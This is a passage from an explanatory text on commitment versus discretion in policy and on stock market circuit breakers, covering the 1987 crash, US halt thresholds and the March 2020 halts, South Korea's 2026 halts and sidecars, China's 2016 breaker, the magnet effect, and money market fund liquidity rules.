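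| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse bailouts | 6.2 | 0 |
| Rescue banks | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Suppose this year is good and next year is equally likely to be good or bad. Committing now to refuse bailouts in both years gives 6.2 + 3.1 = 9.3 on average, while rescuing banks in both years gives 8.4. A regulator who had to choose one policy for both years should therefore commit to refusing bailouts. But a regulator who rescues banks this year can choose again next year, refusing bailouts if the year is good and rescuing banks if it is bad. That gives 4.2 + 5.2 = 9.4 on average, slightly more than committing now.

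This comparison depends on how much the regulator would regret the commitment if next year is bad. Good outcomes make no difference, because the regulator can refuse bailouts in a good year under either plan. Haubrich and Ritter call this the "bad news principle" and suggest that it explains why opponents of rules dwell on what could go wrong.

In their later paper, Haubrich and Ritter applied the idea to the inflation model, with k = 1, λ = ½ and a shock variance of 1. If the government must choose once and for all, the rule is better. A government that can wait commits only when the year's shock is between about −1 and 1, so it prefers discretion in 30% of years. Raising the variance by a tenth increases this to 35%. The wait is still usually short, because each year's shock is independent of the last. The chance of going five years without committing is about 0.25% in the original case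 and about 0.5% with the higher variance. These results support waiting for a year with a small shock before committing, but give little support for repeated delay.

A rule already in place has a similar advantage. If abandoning it causes losses, and restoring it later would cause more, a government will keep it in some years when it would not have adopted it. Haubrich and Ritter conclude that uncertainty favours whichever regime is in place. Their simulations support this more strongly for discretion than for rules, because higher variance clearly made governments slower to commit to a rule but hardly changed the size of shock at which they abandoned one.

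### When waiting removes the chance

The value of waiting depends on being able to commit later on similar terms. The regulator in Haubrich and Ritter's example can do so because the example leaves out how banks respond. Banks that expect a rescue may take more risk. If rescuing banks this year raised the chance of a bad year from 50% to more than 55%, the regulator would do better to commit at once.

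Suppose that in the flood plain example from the last section, the cost of levees has a probability p of falling from 6 to 3 next year. If it falls, houses on the plain would have a net benefit of 1. A government that commits today to never building levees keeps the plain empty and gets 0.

If the plain were certain to stay empty for a year, the government should wait. It would get 1 if levees became cheap, and could still commit to not building them if they did not, so waiting would be worth p. But without a binding promise against levees, families will build houses now, expecting the government to protect them. The government then gets 1 if levees become cheap and −2 if they don't, an average of 3p − 2, so waiting is better than committing now only if p exceeds two-thirds. With p = 0.3, the value of waiting drops from 0.3 to −1.1.

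Waiting for news is valuable when the delay leaves everyone else's choices unchanged. It can be worse than committing to an imperfect rule when people use the delay to create the situation the rule was meant to prevent. Haubrich and Ritter themselves give the standard model of capital taxes as a case where waiting has no option value. In that model, a government that has made no promise will want to tax factories at 100% once they exist, so nobody builds any.

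Waiting also makes sense only if there will be enough time to act once the news arrives. Svensson (2010) distinguishes extreme events that leave time for a response, where waiting has option value, from events that may strike before a policy action can take effect. Similarly, a promise about bailouts comes too late if it is made during a panic, because banks have already taken the risks it was meant to change.

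The government on the flood plain has options between making an irrevocable promise and making none. It could promise to build no levees unless their cost falls below 4, which would keep the plain empty and still let the government benefit from cheap levees. But it would have to know in advance what kind of news would justify an exception. Brendon and Ellison (2017), in *Time-Consistently Undominated Policies*, point out that economists revise their models in ways that are hard to foresee. After such a revision, keeping the old plan is a mistake, but replacing it can look like breaking a promise. A one-year ban on building would avoid this difficulty, because the plain would still be empty when the ban expired, and the government could then use what it had learned to decide whether to make a permanent promise.

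## Stock market circuit breakers

In October 1987 trading broke down in many places without any plan, and American exchanges adopted circuit breakers to have an orderly pause ready for the next crash. Their reason differed from the one in the flood plain example, since nobody feared that officials would promise a halt and then refuse to carry it out.

### The crash of October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 508 points, or 22.6%. It had already lost 6% in the week of 5 October and another 9% the week after. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), which brings together the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the futures regulator, described the disruption. Share volume set a record on three trading days in a row. Reports of prices and trades came late, so investors could not be sure what their shares were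 worth. By midday on Tuesday, sellers outnumbered buyers so heavily that many individual shares had stopped trading, and several options and futures exchanges had suspended trading without coordinating. Rumours spread that some clearing houses, the firms that guarantee trades between buyers and sellers, were in financial difficulty. The Dow then rallied to close up 6% on the day.

A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady, an investment banker who later became Treasury secretary, published its report in January 1988. The Brady report observed that the disorder had itself worked as a kind of circuit breaker. Trading will stop anyway in a bad enough crash, so the exchanges could either design coordinated halts beforehand or rely on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

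Exchanges need a rule mainly so that they can halt trading together. A share, an option on that share and a future on an index that includes it are close substitutes, so if only one exchange stops trading, sellers can move to another. No exchange can halt the whole market by itself, and it is hard to negotiate a halt with a dozen others during a crash.

When the SEC approved the rules, it also reasoned that a pause would let investors find out what had happened and give buyers time to come forward. It added that the halts were not meant to keep prices from reaching a new level. A further fall after a halt therefore does not prove that the halt failed, although newspapers often treat it as proof.

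### Thresholds that shrank

The first rules took effect in October 1988. A fall of 250 points in the Dow stopped trading for one hour, and a fall of 400 points stopped it for two. The President's Working Group had proposed these figures in a report because they came to about 12% and 20% of the index. The group expected quarterly reviews to keep them at those percentages, but the exchanges left both figures unchanged until 1997, while the Dow more than tripled.

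| Date | Level of the Dow | First threshold | Second threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | about 2,100 | 250 points = 12% | 400 points = 19% |
| July 1996 | about 5,600 | 250 points = 4.5% | 400 points = 7% |
| January 1997 | about 6,500 | 350 points = 5.4% | 550 points = 8.5% |
| 27 October 1997 | 7,715 | 350 points = 4.5% | 550 points = 7.1% |

The first three index levels follow from the percentages that the exchanges and regulators gave at the time. A 250-point fall was 12% with the Dow at 2,100 and 4.5% with it at 5,600.

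Regulators noticed the problem well before it did any harm. The SEC and the futures regulator urged the exchanges to raise the thresholds in July 1996 and again, more strongly, that October. The exchanges had to agree among themselves first, and in January 1997 they chose 350 and 550 points. The SEC approved the increase but still thought the figures too low. Within nine months the market had risen enough to cancel out the increase.

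On 27 October 1997, circuit breakers halted trading twice. The first halt began at 2:36 p.m. When trading resumed half an hour later, the Dow lost another 200 points in the 24 minutes before the second halt. If the exchanges had kept the first threshold at 12%, it would have been 926 points, based on a Dow of 7,715. The Dow fell 554 points that day, so trading would not have stopped.

Staff of the agencies in the President's Working Group on Financial Markets found that nobody had needed the pause. Brokers were not short of capital, computer systems handled the volume, and most traders just waited for the market to reopen. Half of the S&P 500 shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange were trading again within two minutes of the end of the first halt. Reaching that point had taken six minutes on an ordinary morning four days earlier. The staff suspected that fear of an early close had made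 the last half-hour worse. They also said that an early close on a day when many options expire could have caused severe losses for firms unable to adjust their positions.

This verdict deserves some weight because the regulators were criticising thresholds they had approved themselves. But they also admitted that such a mild day could not show how halts would work in a severe crash, so although the episode was good evidence about where not to set the threshold, it was little evidence about whether halts help.

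### From points to percentages

In April 1998 the exchanges changed the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30% of the Dow. They still converted the percentages into points, but recalculated the points each quarter from the previous month's average close, so the thresholds could drift from the set percentages for no more than three months. The length of a halt depended on the time of day. A 10% fall before 2:00 p.m. stopped trading for an hour, a 10% fall between 2:00 and 2:30 stopped it for half an hour, and a later one did not stop it.

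The exemption for late falls addressed the complaint about early closing in 1997. But the plunge of May 2010 came too late in the day for a halt at the lowest threshold, so in 2012 the exchanges changed the rules so that the first two halts could be triggered until 3:25 p.m. and would last only 15 minutes. They also replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500, lowered the thresholds to 7%, 13% and 20%, and began recalculating the trigger levels daily.

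The MWCB Working Group describes the 7% threshold as effectively a compromise between the mistakes of 1997 and 2010, and concedes that nobody can set these levels precisely. Between 1962 and the group's 2021 report, the S&P 500 fell 7% or more below its previous close on only 16 days. In 2016, members of an SEC advisory committee suggested returning to 10%, partly because traders in China seemed to have rushed to sell as a halt approached, a reaction known as the magnet effect. The exchanges kept the threshold at 7%.

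### How an American halt works

At 7:00 a.m. and again at 8:00 a.m., a data processor that serves all the exchanges calculates the day's three thresholds from the previous day's close. If the S&P 500 closed at 5,000, the thresholds are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000.

From 9:30, the index company calculates the S&P 500 from the latest trade in each share and sends the figure to the processor. When the index falls to 4,650, the processor sends a message to the exchanges. Each share's primary exchange, the one that lists it, stops trading in the share and announces the halt, and the other exchanges then stop too. In March 2020, each halt covered more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 options contracts.

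The messages take time to travel, so a few trades still happen after a halt begins. Connault (2020), writing for the exchange IEX, found a trade of 100 eBay shares on one exchange more than 60 milliseconds after Nasdaq, eBay's primary exchange, halted the stock. Options exchanges later cancelled about 5,000 trades that reached the public record after the four halts began.

During the halt, traders can enter and cancel orders, but the exchanges don't match them, so orders that would normally trade immediately accumulate. On 9 March 2020, just before one large fund reopened, the highest bid was $205 and the lowest offer was $187. Buy and sell orders for about 25,000 shares each overlapped around $193.

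After the 15-minute halt, the primary exchange holds a reopening auction, which matches the waiting orders in each share at a single price. Other exchanges can't trade a share until its primary exchange has reopened it. In March 2020 every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the halt ending, so some investors waited close to half an hour. Since October 2020, S&P 500 futures have reopened five minutes before shares, to give traders a price to go by.

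A fall to 4,350 starts the same sequence again, and a fall to 4,000 ends trading for the day. The first two halts can each happen only once a day, so if the index recovers after the first and then drops through 4,650 again, trading continues.

The index updates every second but can still lag the market, because it uses the previous day's price for any share that has not yet traded that morning. Suppose investors now value every share at 8% less than yesterday, but shares making up only 60% of the index have traded. The index will show a fall of 0.6 × 8 = 4.8%, which is too small to trigger a halt. Connault found this effect in the trading of 9 March 2020. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 had already fallen 7% by about 9:10, before the market opened. The official index showed a fall of 3.6% one second after the opening and 5.6% two seconds later. By then all the index's Nasdaq shares had traded,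 but only 200 of its 369 New York Stock Exchange shares had. The index reached the threshold at 9:34, about four minutes later than it would have with current prices for every share.

### The four halts of March 2020

| Date | Halt began | Main news | Lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | Spread of Covid-19, collapse in the oil price | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| Thursday 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | Health authorities declare a pandemic | −9.6% | −9.5% |
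| Monday 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | Shutdowns spread across the American economy | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| Wednesday 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | No single event, prices fall in many markets | −9.8% | −5.2% |

All four were first-level halts. The index fell further after each one, and on three of the four days it closed below the level at which trading had stopped. On 16 March the index fell to within a percentage point of the second threshold, although the Federal Reserve had cut interest rates almost to zero the day before.

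Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so some exchange staff and traders asked whether the rule should apply that early. A task force that the SEC had requested in late 2019 considered applying the rule only from 9:45, or using a higher threshold for the first 15 minutes. It rejected both ideas because the first minutes are often the most volatile and a simple rule is easier for traders to prepare for. According to the MWCB Working Group, several members had doubts after the first halt but changed their minds after seeing more halts.

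### Judging the halts

The exchanges did much of the research on these halts through the MWCB Working Group, which they formed at the SEC's request. Its advisers came from firms such as BlackRock, Citadel Securities and Jane Street, so the exchanges that ran the rule helped evaluate it, along with firms that traded under it.

The group compared the four halt days with January 2020, when markets were calm, and with the other trading days in the turbulent period from 24 February to 1 May. Second-to-second movements in quoted prices, one of its measures, were larger on the halt days, but soon after the reopening auctions they fell to about the level of the other turbulent days. The opening and reopening auctions together handled roughly as many shares as opening auctions had in January, so buyers and sellers were still trading. The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market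 without causing harm and recommended making the rules permanent without changes.

The finding about harm is better supported than the one about calm. Prices usually move most just after the opening, as the exchanges noted when they defended early halts. On three of the four days, the comparison is between the first few minutes of trading and later in the morning, when prices would probably have moved less even without a halt. The halt of 18 March avoids this problem because it came in the middle of the day, but the index then went from 7% down to almost 10% down before recovering.

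The World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's international trade body, also studied trading before and after the halts. It found that returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative once trading resumed, but that dealers were more reluctant to offer prices after a market-wide halt than after a halt in a single share. Its chief executive took the results as evidence that the American rules were well designed. The study also compared the smallest companies in the S&P 500 with companies just outside it and found no significant difference. But the halts stopped trading in both groups, so this comparison shows only whether index membership mattered.

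*Difference-in-differences* is meant to address the weakness of simple before-and-after comparisons. If the gap between buying and selling prices widens by 5 cents in halted shares and by 2 cents in a comparison group over the same period, the method attributes the extra 3 cents to the halt, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* applied this method to detailed trading records from March 2020. Immediately after trading reopened, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The study concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market despite making conditions worse at first.

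This result need not contradict the exchanges' findings, because volatility could jump in the minutes after an auction and still settle later in the morning. The rise in purchases also fits the SEC's original hope that a pause would give buyers time to arrive. But the method needs a good comparison group, which is hard to find for a market-wide halt. No American share keeps trading during the halt, so the comparison has to come from another day, another market or shares that differ in their exposure to the halt, and any of these might have behaved differently even without the halt.

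Nobody can observe how the same afternoon would have gone without a halt. In *Financial Markets Functioning Well in a Pandemic*, Bauguess (2020) acknowledged this but called the first two halts successes, because prices had been falling without any sign of slowing and began to move in both directions after the pause. He found the second episode reassuring because it looked like a replay of the first. Repetition makes it less likely that the recovery in trading was a fluke, but it does not separate the effect of the halt from the tendency of a steep fall to slow down by itself, which would also show up both times.

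There are also too few near misses for a comparison. Between the introduction of price limits for individual shares, after the 2010 plunge, and the 2021 report, the S&P 500 fell by 6% or more on only five days, all between 9 and 18 March 2020. Trading was halted on four of those days, which leaves only 11 March, when the largest fall was 6.07%.

The evidence that the circuit breakers worked mechanically is much firmer. In 2020, the exchanges stopped thousands of shares within moments of one another and restarted them in order, which had not happened in 1987. The Brady report wanted planned halts to replace disorderly ones, and by that standard the circuit breakers succeeded, though the exchanges' systems might have stayed up without any halt.

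It is also unclear whether the pause needs to last 15 minutes. Connault says computers do not need that long to run an auction. He saw bursts of cancelled orders during the halt of 9 March that looked like people stepping in, but he left it to traders to say whether the time was useful. In the plunge of May 2010, an automatic pause in S&P 500 futures lasted five seconds, and share prices began to rise at about the same time. This suggests that a very short pause may sometimes be enough, though again we cannot know what would have happened without it.

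### South Korea in 2026

The United States had market-wide halts on five days between 1988 and 2020. South Korea's main share market had more than twice as many in 2026 alone.

The Korea Exchange stops all trading in its KOSPI market for 20 minutes when the KOSPI index has stayed at least 8% below the previous close for one minute. It halts trading again at 15% and closes the market for the day at 20%, according to NewsTomato's *코스피 8% 급락에 서킷브레이커 발동…올해 들어 8번째* (2026). Unlike the American rule, the one-minute condition prevents momentary plunges from triggering a halt.

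News reports disagree about the number of halts because one widely used count fell one short in July. CNA's *South Korea's KOSPI tumbles 8%, triggering circuit breakers for sixth time* (2026) covered the halt of 7 July. *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), a Yonhap news agency report in The Korea Times, counted the 13 July halt as the seventh, and NewsTomato counted the 28 July halt as the eighth. Trading stopped again on 29 July. Another Yonhap report in The Korea Times, with the same headline as the first, also called this halt the eighth, but it was the ninth.

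The error carried over into the autumn. The tenth halt came on 15 October, so the halt on 6 November was the eleventh. 윤 (2026), in *미국발 'AI 쇼크' 韓 증시 초토화⋯'검은 금요일' 코스피 5000선 붕괴*, gave the total as eleven, but Yonhap's report in The Korea Times, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026), gave it as ten. The total in early December was at least eleven and probably no higher, since coverage of the sharp falls later in November mentions only a milder measure.

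Most of the halts since June followed falls in technology shares, though the one on 13 July came after new strikes between the United States and Iran. On 6 November investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the American midterm elections would slow the building of AI data centres. The KOSPI opened 2.2% down and trading stopped three and a half minutes later. The index fell as far as 8.8% below the previous close and finished 6.0% down, according to 파이낸셜뉴스's *66개종목 연중 최저가·코스피 이틀간 11% 폭락…숫자로 본 증시급락(종합)* (2026). The market seems to have steadied after the halt, but, as in March 2020, it might have done so anyway.

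The KOSPI's concentration in two chipmakers helps explain why it crossed the 8% threshold so often. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix made up 57% of the market's value at their peak in late June and about 46% on 6 November. At the June weights, a 14% fall in both companies would lower the index by 0.57 × 14 ≈ 8% even if no other share moved. The rule could then halt trading in hundreds of companies because of bad news about two. The fall on 6 November was broad, with 760 shares down and 131 up, but the same 8% threshold applies whether a fall is broad or confined to a few large companies.

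### Sidecars and the effect of frequent use

The milder measure, called a sidecar, responds to sharp moves in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell the index at a later date. When futures fall sharply, traders can profit by buying them and selling the underlying shares, which their computers do in bulk. This program trading spreads the fall to the share market. When futures on the KOSPI 200, an index of large companies, have been up or down at least 5% for one minute, a sidecar suspends program purchases after a rise or program sales after a fall for five minutes. Ordinary orders and futures trading continue.

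Im (2026) reports in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* that the main market had 49 sidecars by 23 September 2026, more than one a week and nearly double the 26 in the crisis year of 2008. The smaller Kosdaq market had another 32. September had been quiet up to then, but the main market had at least four more sidecars in November. One came on 5 November, as described in The Korea Herald's *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), and another came the next morning, soon after the full halt ended.

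*Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports that critics argue such frequent use has weakened the device. They say that high-speed trading has grown since the exchange designed the rule, that orders may build up during the five minutes and all reach the market afterwards, and that five minutes is too short to change investors' minds about what shares are worth. On 28 and 29 July, a sidecar took effect early in the day, but prices kept falling and a full halt followed.

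Those two days are weaker evidence than they seem, because the critics have picked the days on which sidecars looked worst. The main market had 43 sidecars by 30 July but only nine full halts, so at least 34 sidecars did not end in a halt. That doesn't prove that the sidecars prevented anything, because some followed rises and many falls would have stopped short of 8% anyway.

Other observers blame the market instead of the rule. Shin Se-don, an economist at Sookmyung Women's University, told Lee that prices had risen so far that a correction was inevitable. If he is right, a sidecar could not be expected to stop the fall, and its failure is no argument against it. But this defence also implies that sidecars have very little use.

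The United States once had a sidecar too, and it seems to have triggered often because its threshold was out of date. The New York Stock Exchange introduced it in 1988, with a threshold of 12 points in S&P 500 futures. That was between 4% and 5% of the index at the time, but nobody adjusted it as the index rose, and by early 1998 it was little more than 1%. The sidecar triggered 37 times in 1997. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets noted that the orders it held back had never been unbalanced enough to justify halting trading in even one stock, and called the rule outdated. The United States abolished it in 1999.

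South Korea's threshold can't have shrunk in this way because it is a percentage, and Im dates the current rules to 2001. Unusually large price swings triggered the sidecars of 2026. So the American case gives no direct reason to abolish the Korean device. It does suggest checking whether the orders that a Korean sidecar holds back are ever so one-sided that releasing them at once would have disrupted trading.

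A fixed percentage can still be a poor guide when volatility changes. An 8% fall is extraordinary if the market typically moves 1% a day, but if it typically moves 4%, the fall is only twice the usual size and traders may have prepared for it. Setting the threshold by how large a fall the exchanges and clearing houses can handle is better than raising it in volatile times. The Brady report proposed halts for days when the trading system could no longer cope, and a system can fail under a flood of orders even if such floods are common. American regulators reasoned along these lines in 1998, when they cited the markets' greater capacity as grounds for higher thresholds.

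Frequent use may also have a benefit. The MWCB Working Group reports that traders were unsure of some procedures during the first halt of March 2020 and less so afterwards. S&P 500 shares reopened fastest after the fourth halt, partly because it came at midday, when every share had already been trading. Practice could make traders better at handling halts even if the Korean critics whom Lee quotes are right to doubt that a sidecar still affects prices. Those critics offer opinions but no measurements. To find out whether repeated use has made sidecars less effective, researchers would have to compare those of early 2026 with later ones that followed similar falls.

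Hong Kong and the United States have rules that could replace South Korea's. When a share's price moves too far in five minutes, Hong Kong lets it keep trading but only within a set price range for the next five minutes. The United States uses price limits for individual shares alongside its market-wide halts. Because these limits apply to each share separately, a plunge in two chipmakers need not interrupt trading in everything else. Market experts told Im in September that South Korea should revise its rule, but the exchange was still using the same 5% threshold on 23 November, when it suspended program trading for five minutes for the second session in a row (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026).

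## How people react in advance to a known threshold

Exchanges publish their circuit breaker thresholds so that traders can prepare for a halt, but one way to prepare is to sell before it begins. This selling may bring about the halt, which is known as the magnet effect. In the flood plain example, by contrast, families who believed the rule against levees reacted in advance by staying away, which was the purpose of the rule.

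### Why traders might sell early

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, studied traders who have to buy or sell for their own reasons, such as a need for cash. They normally spread a large order over time, but if a trading halt seems close, they trade sooner because they may not be able to trade later.

In an invented example, the index is down 6%, trading halts at 7%, and investors want to sell $2 billion of shares in total. Each billion sold at once lowers the index by another 0.6 points. If they sell half now and half in the afternoon, the first sales leave the index down 6.6%, and it has time to recover before the rest. If they fear a halt and sell everything now, the index is down 7.2% and trading stops, although nobody has learned anything new about the shares.

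Subrahmanyam also considered a circuit breaker that halts a large market and a smaller one together. Some traders move to the smaller market, where prices then swing more, while the large market becomes calmer. An exchange that looks only at its own prices could therefore overestimate how much its circuit breaker reduces volatility, because some of that volatility has moved to the other market.

A later paper, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017), models who sells early and by how much. Two groups of investors disagree about what shares will be worth at the end of the day, and the optimists borrow to buy more of them. An investor who has $100 and borrows another $100 to buy shares loses everything if the price halves. The investor can sell as the price falls while the market is open, but not after it closes. In the model, prices can fall by any amount during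 the closure and investors will not risk losing everything, so the optimists refuse to hold any shares with borrowed money once the market closes. The pessimists have to buy the shares the optimists give up, so the price falls until the pessimists are willing to put all their wealth into shares.

The optimists are thus the ones who sell early. They begin to cut their borrowing before the index reaches the limit because they see prices becoming more volatile.

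In the main example, the threshold is a 5% fall, and pessimists own 10% of all wealth and expect shares to gain 2 percentage points less over a full day than optimists do. A quarter of the way through the day, the breaker lowers the price near the limit by up to 1.2% and raises volatility near the limit to 6% a day, almost twice what it would be without a breaker. So news that makes shares worth 1% less lowers their price by about 2%, because the price also falls from a value that mostly reflects the optimists' view towards one that reflects only the pessimists'. Three-quarters of the way through the day, the same news lowers the price by about 1.5%, because a closure would trap investors for less time. The effect on volatility is stronger when there are fewer pessimists, because the price has further to fall.

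These figures depend on several strong assumptions. The model has no panic, hidden information or shortage of buyers, so the breaker has little to fix, and the model shows the harms of halts better than their benefits. A halt in the model lasts until the end of the day, so it poorly represents a 15-minute pause. Liu (2023) adds that the model has only one stock, so it leaves out how a fall in some shares spreads to others.

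The assumption about borrowing matters most. Chen and his co-authors also tried a version in which prices could fall only so far during a closure, so optimists could keep some shares bought with borrowed money. The breaker still raised volatility when optimists began with 30% or 60% of wealth, but when they began with 90%, as in the main example, it lowered volatility and raised prices. The published article, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), is more balanced, concluding that a breaker can make investors better or worse off, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or to speculate on mistaken beliefs.

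### China in January 2016

China's stock market circuit breaker was an unusually harsh test of the theory. Regulators introduced it on 1 January 2016 to steady the market after the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, fell 45% between June and August 2015. A 5% move in the index in either direction halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

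On Monday 4 January, the first trading day, the index spent most of the morning about 4% down, according to a UBS note reported by the financial news site 鉅亨網 (2016). It reached the first threshold at 1:12 p.m. After the pause, it fell another 2 percentage points in less than seven minutes, and the market closed almost an hour and a half early.

The China Securities Regulatory Commission defended the rule the next morning, saying that the halt had given investors some time to cool off and that the market needed time to adapt, in a statement reprinted in 科技日报's *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016). On Thursday 7 January the index hit the first threshold at about 9:42 a.m. and the second two minutes after trading resumed (唐, 2016), ending the day's trading after about a quarter of an hour.

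That evening the exchanges suspended the rule. The regulator now said that some investors had traded early as the index neared a threshold and pulled it down faster, according to 看看新闻 (2016). But it denied that the circuit breaker was the main reason for the slump. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) blamed thresholds that were too low and too close together.

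China's narrow spacing between thresholds clearly made closures more likely. After a first halt, the Chinese market could fall only 2 more percentage points before it shut for the day, while the American market can fall 6 more before the next pause and 13 more before a closure. On three of the four halt days of March 2020, the S&P 500 fell more than 2 points beyond its first threshold. If the American market had used China's spacing and traders had behaved the same way, it would have closed early on all three days.

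Trading on 4 January also suggests that traders feared the closure more than the pause. The index stayed within about a percentage point of the first threshold for most of the morning without being pulled down to it. The last six minutes of trading, after the pause, accounted for 11% of the day's trading in the index's shares, about two and a half times the day's average pace. Some of that would have been a backlog from the pause, but the contrast fits Chen and his co-authors' model, in which the damage comes from being unable to trade for the rest of the day.

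There was other bad news on the morning of 7 January. The Chinese currency was falling, Brent crude had dropped below $35 a barrel, and American shares had lost more than 1% overnight, according to 李 (2016), in *A股再度熔断 “心结”待解价值渐显*. Investors also worried about new share issues and about the expiry, due on 8 January, of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The regulator had tried to calm the second fear by pointing out that these shareholders' sales through ordinary exchange trading came to only about 0.7% of the value of all tradable shares. After the market closed on 7 January, the regulator published new limits on those sales.

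This news could easily explain a 5% fall. It is a less convincing explanation for a further 2-point fall in two minutes, right after a pause meant to let people think, although the currency was still moving that morning.

Researchers have tried to separate the effect of circuit breakers from the effect of the news that moves prices. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, examined second-by-second prices of index futures. As the index approached a threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely, but ordinary volatility and the chance that the next price would be lower did not change. Traders wanted to trade more, while the orders available to trade against did not increase. The researchers found no such link between jumps and the distance to the threshold in a period without breakers, even though the index fell far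 enough during that period to have triggered a halt.

That comparison is useful, but the rule lasted four trading days, and trading halted on only two of them. The study also treats the new rule as the main difference between the periods because it finds no major economic news in January, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the events of 7 January. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (Wong, Kong and Li, 2020) found a magnet effect in share prices as well as in the index, based on the same few triggers.

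The closeness of the thresholds probably explains why two bad days became two closures. It doesn't explain why the days were bad.

### Money market funds in March 2020

American money market funds are better evidence, because many funds faced the same threshold at the same time and some were much closer to it than others. A money market fund takes cash from companies and households and lends it for short periods, and its investors can withdraw at any time. Prime funds lend mostly to banks and companies. In a crisis they may be unable to sell those loans quickly, so they pay investors who withdraw from their weekly liquid assets, which are cash, government debt and other assets that turn into cash within a week.

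After investors ran from prime funds in 2008, the SEC required the funds to hold at least 30% of their assets in weekly liquid assets, meaning cash and securities that can quickly be turned into cash. A further rule, adopted in 2014 and in force from October 2016, allowed but did not require a fund that fell below 30% to suspend withdrawals for up to 10 business days, charge departing investors a fee of up to 2%, or do both. Two of the SEC's five commissioners voted against the rule, and one of them, Kara Stein, warned that investors would rush to leave before a fund could lock them in.

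Withdrawals bring a fund closer to the 30% threshold for liquid assets. Suppose a fund has $100 million, of which $36 million is liquid, and none of its other assets are about to mature. If investors withdraw $8.6 million, the fund has $27.4 million of liquid assets out of $91.4 million, which is 30%. A fund of the same size that starts with $45 million of liquid assets can pay out $21.4 million before it reaches the threshold. Investors in the first fund therefore have more reason to worry that others will withdraw.

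An optional restriction can cause a run even if no fund ever uses it, because even a small chance of a fee can make it sensible for investors to leave. If staying for another week earns an investor 0.01% more than moving to a safer fund, a 2% fee would cost 200 times that gain, so leaving is better whenever the chance of a fee that week exceeds 0.5%.

In the two weeks from 9 March 2020, investors withdrew $96 billion from prime funds for institutions, about 30% of the funds' assets. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, compared each fund's daily flows with the liquid assets it had reported two days earlier, the latest figure investors could see. They controlled for fund size, age, yield, fees, portfolio risk and bank ownership.

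In the month before the crisis, a fund's liquid assets made no difference to withdrawals. During the crisis, a fund with 6.5 points less in liquid assets lost an extra 0.9% of its assets a day, about a third of the average daily outflow. The link was stronger for funds closer to the threshold. The same 6.5-point difference was associated with extra outflows of about 2% a day for funds with liquid assets below 40%, compared with about 1.5% for funds above 50%.

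Investors might have been avoiding funds that were short of cash, so Li and colleagues ran two more tests. Funds also publish their daily liquid assets, which turn into cash within one day. Anyone worried about getting money out should care about that figure at least as much, but it could not trigger a fee or a suspension, and it had no detectable effect on withdrawals. The second test used the run of September 2008, before the rule existed. The link between liquid assets and withdrawals was about one-seventh as strong then, and it did not strengthen near 30%.

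The test with daily liquid assets is the more convincing of the two. Funds had no official measure of weekly liquid assets in 2008, so the researchers had to estimate it from the funds' holdings. Investors may have ignored the figure because they could not see it. Li and colleagues accept that daily publication may have made the rush of 2020 worse.

Withdrawals also reduce liquid assets, so low liquidity could appear to cause withdrawals when the reverse was true. To address this, the study used loans whose maturity dates, set before the crisis, fell during it. These loans gave some funds more cash than others for reasons unrelated to that week's withdrawals, and the link between low liquidity and withdrawals remained.

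The study is good evidence that the threshold influenced which funds lost the most money, but weaker evidence about the size of the run as a whole. Institutional prime funds also lost about 30% of their assets in 2008, when no such threshold existed.

Only one prime money market fund for institutions saw its weekly liquid assets fall below the 30% threshold in March 2020. It imposed neither a fee nor a suspension, but investors kept leaving and it decided to close in July.

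### American traders before the March 2020 halts

Share traders seem to have behaved differently in the same month. The World Federation of Exchanges found that they tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the four market-wide halts, which is the opposite of a magnet effect. Kodres, in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, thought the same halts did show a magnet effect, because prices fell faster as they neared the threshold. The federation's measure is more direct, since prices can also fall faster when bad news arrives quickly, but the federation represents the exchanges that run these halts.

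March 2020 was also a poor test of whether investors rush to sell shares before a trading halt, because three of the four halts came within minutes of the opening and left little time to do so.

Chen and his co-authors had more data, using trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the market was from the nearest threshold. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that as this distance shrank, volatility rose at an increasing rate, further falls became more likely and trading picked up. These results fit their model, but a market close to a 7% threshold has already fallen a long way, and large falls tend to bring volatility with or without a circuit breaker.

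The Chinese and American findings can both be right. A trader caught by the first American threshold has to wait about 15 minutes and usually has little reason to expect a closure that day, whereas one caught by China's second threshold had to wait until the next morning.

### When a known threshold does harm

A public threshold causes this kind of harm when people can act before the indicator reaches it, acting early benefits them, and their early action pushes the indicator towards the threshold. If any of these conditions is missing, the rush to act early does not reinforce itself.

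Caution near a known limit can restrain a boom as well as worsen a crash. Chen and his co-authors also modelled a limit 5% above the opening price. Optimists again cut their borrowing as the price neared the limit. This again lowered the price, but this time the fall moved the market away from the limit, and volatility near it decreased.

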